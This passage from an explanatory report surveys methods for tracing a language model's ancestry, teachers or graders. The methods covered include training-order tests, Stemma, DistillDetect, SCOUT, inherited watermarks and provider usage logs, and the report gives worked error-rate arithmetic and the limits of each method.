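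Access to the suspect model is fairly easy to get. The test works best with exact probabilities, but on one OLMo model it gave a p-value of 0.00016 using a single sampled answer for each of 3 million prompts. At OpenAI's May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini, a typical test would have cost about $179. The parent's ordered training data is harder to get, since most developers keep it secret. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles, so outsiders could check the result.

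### Searching for several ancestors at once

An investigator often has a long list of possible parents. Testing them one by one is risky because the errors add up. With 100 unrelated candidates and a 1% false-positive rate for each, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

if the errors are independent. Model Provenance Set, the method from Qiu and colleagues, instead judges each candidate against the rest of the pool:

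1. Send the same prompts, by default 100,000 unfinished sentences, to the suspect and every candidate.
2. Measure how far each candidate's next token differs from the suspect's, either by checking whether they are identical or by comparing their meanings.
3. Find the closest candidate and calculate how much it stands out from the pool's average.
4. For each prompt, randomly swap the results among the candidates. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often some candidate stands out as much by chance.
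5. If that happens in 5% of the repetitions or fewer, move the closest candidate into the "provenance set" and start again with those that remain. Otherwise, stop.

The researchers collected 455 models with up to about 3 billion parameters. When a pool of 50 candidates contained two true ancestors, the method returned a set of 2.1 models on average, and that set included both ancestors in 96% of cases. In a separate task, the method tested whether a model descended from anything in the pool. More than 97% of the models it flagged were descendants, and it flagged more than 97% of all descendants.

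The "several ancestors" in these experiments were a parent and a grandparent in a chain of fine-tuning. Qiu and colleagues mention merging as a reason for allowing several ancestors, but they selected models with a stated base they had been fine-tuned from and did not test merges. The 96% may therefore not apply to a model merged from, say, five specialists.

The mathematical guarantee is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. The proof assumes that all true ancestors are equally similar to the suspect model, but in the experiments, grandparents were less similar than parents. The proof therefore doesn't cover the high success rate for two ancestors, which was measured only on the models tested.

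The results don't show how much further training the method can tolerate, since the researchers counted generations instead of training tokens. Similarity in exact next tokens faded faster over two generations than similarity in meaning. Larger pools of models helped find grandparents but made it harder to identify a single parent, probably because they were more likely to include similar models from the same family.

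### Shared mistakes

Two good models will agree on most questions because both answer them correctly. Stemma therefore looks for agreement on wrong answers. The name comes from the study of manuscripts, where scholars trace inherited variants to work out which copy came from which.

Zhang and colleagues ask the possible parent each of 3,000 multiple-choice questions several times, moving the options so that each appears once under every letter. They keep the questions on which the model consistently and confidently chooses the same wrong option, discard those on which an unrelated model tends to make the same mistake, and select the best 40 of the rest. The suspect model answers these 40 questions with the options in four different orders, and its score is the share of the 160 answers that match the possible parent's mistakes.

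A descendant inherits many of its parent's answers to multiple-choice questions. In one illustration, an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 7B chose the same answer as its base model on 39 of 40 selected questions. An unrelated Qwen3 model matched the base on 10, the number expected from random guessing among four options.

The main test compared 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models in seven family groups, and 98 of the pairs were related. At a threshold allowing 1% false positives, Stemma detected 87.8% of the related pairs. Its detection rate was 93.5% in a second test that varied the models' system prompts, sampling settings and other conditions of use. Checking a suspect model takes about 38 seconds on one GPU.

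Each group included one merged model, and six of the seven included a distilled model, but Zhang and colleagues report only the combined detection rate. They compared every model with two possible parents from its group, so 12 related pairs included a distilled model and 14 included a merged one. Stemma missed 12 related pairs in total, so it could have missed every distilled pair or none of them.

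In this test of Stemma, a distilled model counts as related to the base it started from. For example, the correct answer for a Mistral model that learned from a DeepSeek reasoning model is "Mistral". Even a perfect score on the distilled models therefore wouldn't show that Stemma can find a teacher. The study also doesn't break down its results by amount of further training, and it assumes that the suspect model's developer hasn't tried to evade the test.

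### Do the error rates hold elsewhere?

A test's published error rates can change greatly when another team runs it. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents LLMPrint, which uses optimised prompts to reveal which of two words a model prefers. Its developers report high detection rates and almost no false positives on about 700 fine-tuned or compressed models. Qiu and colleagues measured 95% accuracy, but Zhang and colleagues found that it detected only 7.1% of related model pairs at a 1% false-positive rate.

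One reason is that Zhang and colleagues ran a cut-down version, because the full one would have taken more than 240 days of GPU time. The format of the prompts also matters. In their main test, base models received plain text, while most of the suspects received the same text in a chat format. An older method that compares next tokens detected 19.4% of related pairs under those conditions and 81.6% when every model received plain text, while Stemma's rate barely changed. An investigator who can query a suspect only through a chat product should therefore distrust any error rate measured on plain text.

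Similar training data can cause false matches too. Kuditipudi and colleagues applied the same next-token comparison to two Pythia models trained separately on nearly the same text. The two models agreed with each other more often than one of them agreed with its own fine-tuned version, and the test would have classified them as related, with a p-value of about 0.00001. A small p-value is misleading if the null hypothesis doesn't account for innocent causes of similarity, such as similar training data.

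### One thousand pairs, ten of them related

Even a test whose error rates are accurate can produce mostly false matches if few of the models are related. Suppose an investigator checks 1,000 pairs, of which 10 are related. The test has 95% power, meaning that it flags 95% of related pairs, and a 1% false-positive rate. The expected numbers of correct and false matches are

10 × 0.95 = 9.5

990 × 0.01 = 9.9

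The test flags about 19 pairs, and about half of them are wrong. The rate of correct matches depends heavily on how common related pairs are:

| Related pairs among 1,000 | Correct matches | False matches | Share of matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 9.99 | 9% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 49% |
| 100 | 95 | 9 | 91% |
| 500 | 475 | 5 | 99% |

Published scores often correspond to the bottom row. In the task where Qiu and colleagues' method was right about more than 97% of the models it flagged, half of all the models were descendants. A method that was right about exactly 97% there would have a false-positive rate of about 3%. If only 10 models in 1,000 were descendants, it would flag about 39, and about 30 of those would be wrong.

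An accusation therefore needs much stronger evidence than a match at the 1% level. One option is a stricter threshold, such as one in a million. The 990 unrelated pairs would then produce about 0.001 false matches, and the training-order test would still have detected 25 of its 29 Pythia models. Stemma can't support such a threshold yet, because 672 unrelated pairs are far too few to measure an error rate that low. Zhang and colleagues say nobody should use Stemma's scores as the only basis for attribution or enforcement.

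A second test also helps. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, about 99% of the pairs that both tests flag will be related. Two tests that compare answers may not be independent, since similar training data could cause errors in both, so comparing the models' weights is a better check on a match found by comparing answers. Other evidence, such as a leftover copyright notice, can justify starting with higher odds that two models are related.

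False matches matter less to an operator screening a fleet than to an accuser. In the example, the operator would look more closely at about 19 pairs instead of 1,000, with about a 40% chance of missing at least one of the 10 related pairs. If a false match points to an untested ancestor, the worst result is an unnecessary evaluation. The operator could therefore reasonably choose a looser threshold, accepting more false matches to miss fewer real ones.

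A negative result is less useful because the operator can test only against models whose weights, answers or training data are available, and those of another company's internal checkpoint usually aren't. In the coding-fleet example, the tests would probably identify the base model, which the company already knew. They wouldn't identify the checkpoint that wrote the repairs or the grader that chose them, because the adapter inherited no weights from either. Finding those would require evidence from the text itself.

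## Can the teacher be identified when only text passed between the models?

Auditors can often identify a teacher from its student's answers alone, provided the teacher is on their list of candidates. In September 2026, one method identified the right teacher for 12 publicly released models, even though developers had trained those models further after distillation. The method works much worse when the candidates are close relatives, as a company's internal checkpoints usually are. A company can prepare other evidence by watermarking the teacher's text or logging what it writes and grades.

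| Evidence | Who can look for it | What has to be in place before the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Habits in the student's answers | Anyone who can question the student and the candidate teachers | Nothing, though some tests need a copy of the student from before the transfer |
| A watermark in the teacher's text | Whoever holds the key | The watermark |
| A pattern in a grader's scores | Whoever runs the grader | The pattern |
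| Usage logs | Whoever runs the teacher | Logging, and a rule for keeping the logs |

### Similar answers without a shared teacher

A student that learned only from text has none of its teacher's weights, so auditors can compare only the two models' behaviour. Even unrelated models can behave alike if they were trained on the same public text.

In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) measured how strong this effect is. They gave 32 open models the same 250 short prompts, such as "The capital of Burkina Faso is", and listed each model's 20 most likely next tokens for each prompt. The similarity score for two models is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number of different tokens across the two lists. If two models share 8 tokens, their lists contain 32 different tokens, and the score is 8/32, or 0.25.

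Pairs with no documented relationship had an average similarity score of 0.22, and fine-tuned models averaged 0.39 with their base models. Three pairs that shared all their training data but no weights averaged 0.48, so shared data had made them more alike than fine-tuned models were to their bases. GPT-2 and OPT, two older models that different companies trained independently on overlapping web text, scored 0.40. Wu and colleagues conclude that no score based only on answers can distinguish two training histories that produce the same answers.

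TokenPrint is still useful for narrowing a search. For five models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, it ranked 33 candidate parents. The documented parent, meaning the Qwen or Llama base model that the student started from, came first once and second four times, behind a close relative. The test did not try to identify R1, the teacher.

In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues looked for the teacher's influence by checking how often 13 other models gave the same first token as DeepSeek-V3, a close relative of R1. The four R1 students agreed with it on 77% to 85% of prompts, but two ordinary Qwen3 models agreed on 86%. As a group, the students' agreement rates were not significantly different from those of the other models (p = 0.13). However, a Llama model distilled from R1 agreed with DeepSeek-V3 on 79% of prompts, compared with 69% for the Llama model it came from. Distillation had apparently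 moved it towards the teacher, but an auditor could see this only by comparing it with the original Llama model.

### Comparing a student with its earlier self

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents *DistillDetect*, a method for making that comparison systematically. An auditor collects answers from each candidate teacher and measures how much better the student predicts them than an earlier checkpoint of the student did. The likely teacher is the candidate for whose answers the student's predictions improved most.

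The subtraction matters because some models write more predictable text than others. Without it, the method never identified the teacher when that teacher was one of two reasoning models. Rawat and colleagues, using the subtraction, picked the right teacher from four candidates for all 19 students they had trained, and from ten candidates for seven public models distilled from R1. In a test with a small Qwen student, training on 32 of a teacher's answers was enough for the signal to appear.

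The method needs the student's probabilities as well as its text, and it needs the teacher's full reasoning. When the researchers used only R1's final answers, they couldn't identify R1 as the teacher of any of the public models. Many commercial models hide their reasoning, so an outsider often couldn't apply the method to them.

Real models can also have complicated ancestry. Rawat and colleagues tested Alibaba's QwQ-32B against its own preview version and identified R1 as the most likely teacher. The dates fit, since R1 appeared in January 2025, between the preview and the final model. But when they tested R1, the QwQ preview and OpenAI's o1 both ranked near the top of the list of likely teachers. They call these results preliminary and don't know which model their method would identify if one teacher wrote the training data and another rewrote it.

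### Identifying a teacher by its grammar

An auditor often has neither probabilities nor an earlier checkpoint. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) found that simple similarity measures were not enough to identify a teacher, but grammatical patterns carried a fairly strong signal. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) builds on this with SCOUT, a method that needs only text.

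SCOUT replaces each word with its part of speech and counts sequences of three to five. Many of Qwen3 8B's most distinctive sequences come from variants of "let me", and Llama 3.3 70B's come from numbered headings such as "Step 1". A student might seem close to a candidate only because that candidate writes much like all the others, so SCOUT adjusts the distance:

score = (student's distance from the candidate − other candidates' average distance from it) ÷ spread of the other candidates' distances

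Suppose a student is 0.30 from candidate A and 0.28 from candidate B. The other candidates average 0.50 from A, with a spread of 0.10, and 0.32 from B, with a spread of 0.08. The scores are −2.0 for A and −0.5 for B. SCOUT picks the candidate with the lowest score, so it picks A even though the student is closer to B. If the gap between the two lowest scores is below a threshold, SCOUT does not identify a teacher.

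Deciding whether to name a teacher at all is harder than picking the best match. Both teams tested this by removing the true teacher from the list of candidates and counting how often the method accepted a wrong one. They set the threshold for acceptance using either students of the same teachers or only students of other teachers. The second option is closer to a real investigation of an unfamiliar model.

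| Test | Teachers found | Wrong teacher accepted, familiar teachers | Wrong teacher accepted, unfamiliar teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistillDetect, mathematics, by Rawat and colleagues | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
| DistillDetect, mathematics, by Jang and colleagues | 11 of 19 | 3 of 19 | 10 of 19 |
| SCOUT, mathematics | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| SCOUT, conversation | 15 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |

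SCOUT's record is clearly better, but zero errors in 19 cases is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 15%. The result also depends on how many grammatical patterns SCOUT discards. It discards the 15% that distinguish the candidates least. When Jang and colleagues discarded 25% instead, SCOUT accepted a wrong teacher for 13 of the 19 mathematics students with familiar teachers and for all 19 with unfamiliar ones. Discarding 10% caused no such errors. An auditor with a different list of candidates would have to check this setting again.

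The 12 public models are the best evidence that a teacher's habits last through further training. All descend from two models distilled from R1, and ten of them then went through reinforcement learning or similar training without any more of R1's answers. SCOUT picked R1 from ten candidates for all 12 models, on both mathematical and conversational prompts. With only five mathematical prompts, it identified the teacher correctly for an average of 10.7 of the 12. However, R1 was the correct answer for every one of them. The only models in the test that had not learned from R1 were the two original base models, and SCOUT correctly assigned neither to R1. The test also didn't check whether SCOUT would decline to name a teacher when R1 was not a candidate.

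Jang and colleagues found that further fine-tuning on another source's answers could make the earlier teacher impossible to identify, and they warn that failing to detect a teacher doesn't show that it wasn't used. SCOUT also became much worse at identifying the exact model when closely related models were added to the list. A related method in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) traces individual sentences of a student's reasoning, but it only partly separates the contributions of several teachers.

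### Watermarks that pass into the student

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. In one common design, a secret key and the last few words determine how the vocabulary is split into "green" and "red" lists at each position, and the model slightly favours green words. *TextSeal* (2026) calls a watermark "radioactive" if a model trained on the marked text inherits a detectable preference of this kind.

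The test for an inherited watermark, as *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes it, has four steps:

1. Give the suspect model the marked text, one position at a time.
2. Record the word it considers most likely to come next.
3. Count how many of those words are green.
4. Compare the count with the binomial distribution expected from a model that has never encountered the watermark.

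Suppose half the words are green and the auditor scores 10,000 predictions. An unrelated model should give about 5,000 green words, with a standard deviation of

√(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 50

If 5,200 of the suspect's 10,000 predictions are green, the result is four standard deviations above chance, with a p-value of about 0.00003. The same 52% rate in 1,000 predictions would be weak evidence, with a p-value of about 0.1. The auditor also has to rule out copying, because a model may repeat a green phrase from its input without having trained on the watermark.

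In published experiments, the inherited signal can be extremely strong. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) cites p-values below 10⁻³⁰, even when the test prompts differed from the training data. The signal's strength depends on how much of the training text carried the mark. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports that when 10% of the text was marked, p-values were below 10⁻¹⁰ with access to the student's weights and around 10⁻⁵ without it.

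The strength of the evidence also depends on how the student was trained. In the same work, the p-value was about 10⁻²¹ after one pass through the data and 10⁻³⁵ after four. Full fine-tuning gave 10⁻³², but a low-rank adapter on a compressed model gave only 10⁻¹¹. That is still very strong evidence, though an adapter trained on a mixture with little marked text might escape detection. As with the training-order test, the auditor can set the false-alarm rate in advance, but not the rate of missed students, which depends on the training.

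It is less certain how well these marks last in practice. Rawat and colleagues note that later training can often weaken or remove them, and Jang and colleagues leave the question of whether watermarks survive further training to future work. People can also weaken marks on purpose.

Commercial use is recent. In *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Anthropic announced in August that future Claude models would mark their text with a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method. When several words would work equally well, the method uses a key and the preceding words to make a choice that would otherwise be random. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, new models launched in the EU from 2 August 2026 support marking from the start. Text that Claude wrote before the change, probably including most of the material in the extraction campaigns, would generally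 have no such mark for investigators to find.

Anthropic designed the mark to identify text and didn't discuss in its announcement whether student models inherit it. The mark is sparser in code, where one wrong token can break a program, so the 50,000 marked repairs in the coding-fleet example would carry it mainly in comments and explanations. As marked text spreads across the web, a model could also learn from some of it even if its developer never used Claude.

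### Students that received only grades

A pattern in the grades can reveal a model that only graded answers, which a watermark in text can't do. In *Radioactive Feedback*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had a grader slightly favour certain harmless features of an answer, such as one quotation style over another or one valid way of solving a graph problem over another. If an answer scored at least 60 out of 100, the grader added 5 points for the favoured feature or subtracted 5 for its opposite. The student models wrote all their own training answers and received only the scores.

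The students picked up the preferences. With four features marked at once, their answers shifted towards the favoured options by 7.6 to 15.4 percentage points, depending on the student and the grader. This is good evidence that grades alone can pass on a propensity, although the grader's bias was deliberate and consistent.

To identify a student, Li and colleagues compared its answers with those of 100 similar models that had trained without the marked scores. They detected all eight marked students and falsely flagged none of 40 models from other families. With 100 comparison models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, so the test can't meet the much stricter threshold needed for searching through many models.

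Ordinary fine-tuning eroded preferences about style but left preferences about how to solve a problem almost unchanged after 1,024 training steps. Training aimed at removing the mark cut the effect from about 15 points to 1.8.

This method would not detect the grader in the coding-fleet example, because nobody built a pattern into its scores. If someone had, the pattern would have affected which repairs the engineers kept. But the experiment doesn't show whether the resulting trace would be strong enough to detect, because its students learned by reinforcement learning, while the engineers used the grades to select repairs.

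The SCOUT and DistillDetect experiments used students trained on a teacher's answers to mathematical or conversational prompts, so the reported error rates don't apply to students trained on unrelated data such as lists of numbers. SCOUT would probably do badly with lists of numbers, which have almost no grammar for a student to pick up. DistillDetect might do better because it looks for any shift in the student's predictions towards the teacher's, but that would need a separate test.

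### What the teacher's logs can show

The company that runs a teacher can find evidence of distillation in its own logs, without relying on any trace in the student. The logs may record thousands of accounts sending similar prompts, or a single account requesting worked solutions day and night. According to Rawat and colleagues, AI providers' existing systems for detecting distillation rely mainly on such signals, including details of each request and connections between internet addresses.

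These logs show that someone collected the text, not that anyone trained a model on it. A customer testing a product might send as many prompts as one building a dataset. Rawat and colleagues give no error rates for the providers' systems, and an outsider can't calculate them without knowing which accounts were innocent. The provider also can't see where the text goes after it leaves the service. If a contractor buys 50,000 answers and resells them, the logs identify only the contractor.

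An operator using an outside company's model as a teacher can't normally inspect that company's logs. The operator can keep its own record of every request it sends, but to identify the teacher behind data from a supplier, it has to rely on the supplier's word, a watermark or the kinds of tests described above.

### When the teacher is the company's own

A company investigating its own checkpoints has much better access, including their weights, their full reasoning and earlier copies of the student. In the coding-fleet example, switching off the adapter gives exactly the earlier version that DistillDetect needs. But the candidates might be a dozen checkpoints from the same training run, and SCOUT's ability to identify the exact teacher dropped sharply when the candidates were closely related.

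Logging at the source avoids that difficulty. The software that runs each internal model can record which checkpoint handled a request, who sent it, when, and a hash of the output. Before training starts, another program can look up each file's hash in the log. Edited repairs won't match, but the log will still show the size of the job. For example, 50,000 repairs of 5,000 tokens each would appear as 250 million tokens from one checkpoint, followed by 50,000 requests to the grader.

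This method works equally well for text, grades and lists of numbers, because it records the teacher's work directly. It is probably the simplest measure a company can take for its own models. It also lets reviewers monitor models whose outputs nobody previously checked.

An engineer who copies a checkpoint to another server can run it without leaving an entry in the log, so the company also has to control and record access to the weights. Logging can also fail by accident, as it did for eleven months on the contractor platforms described earlier. The company needs an alert for missing entries, since a checkpoint with broken logging would otherwise look unused. The log should be on a system that the models can't write to directly.
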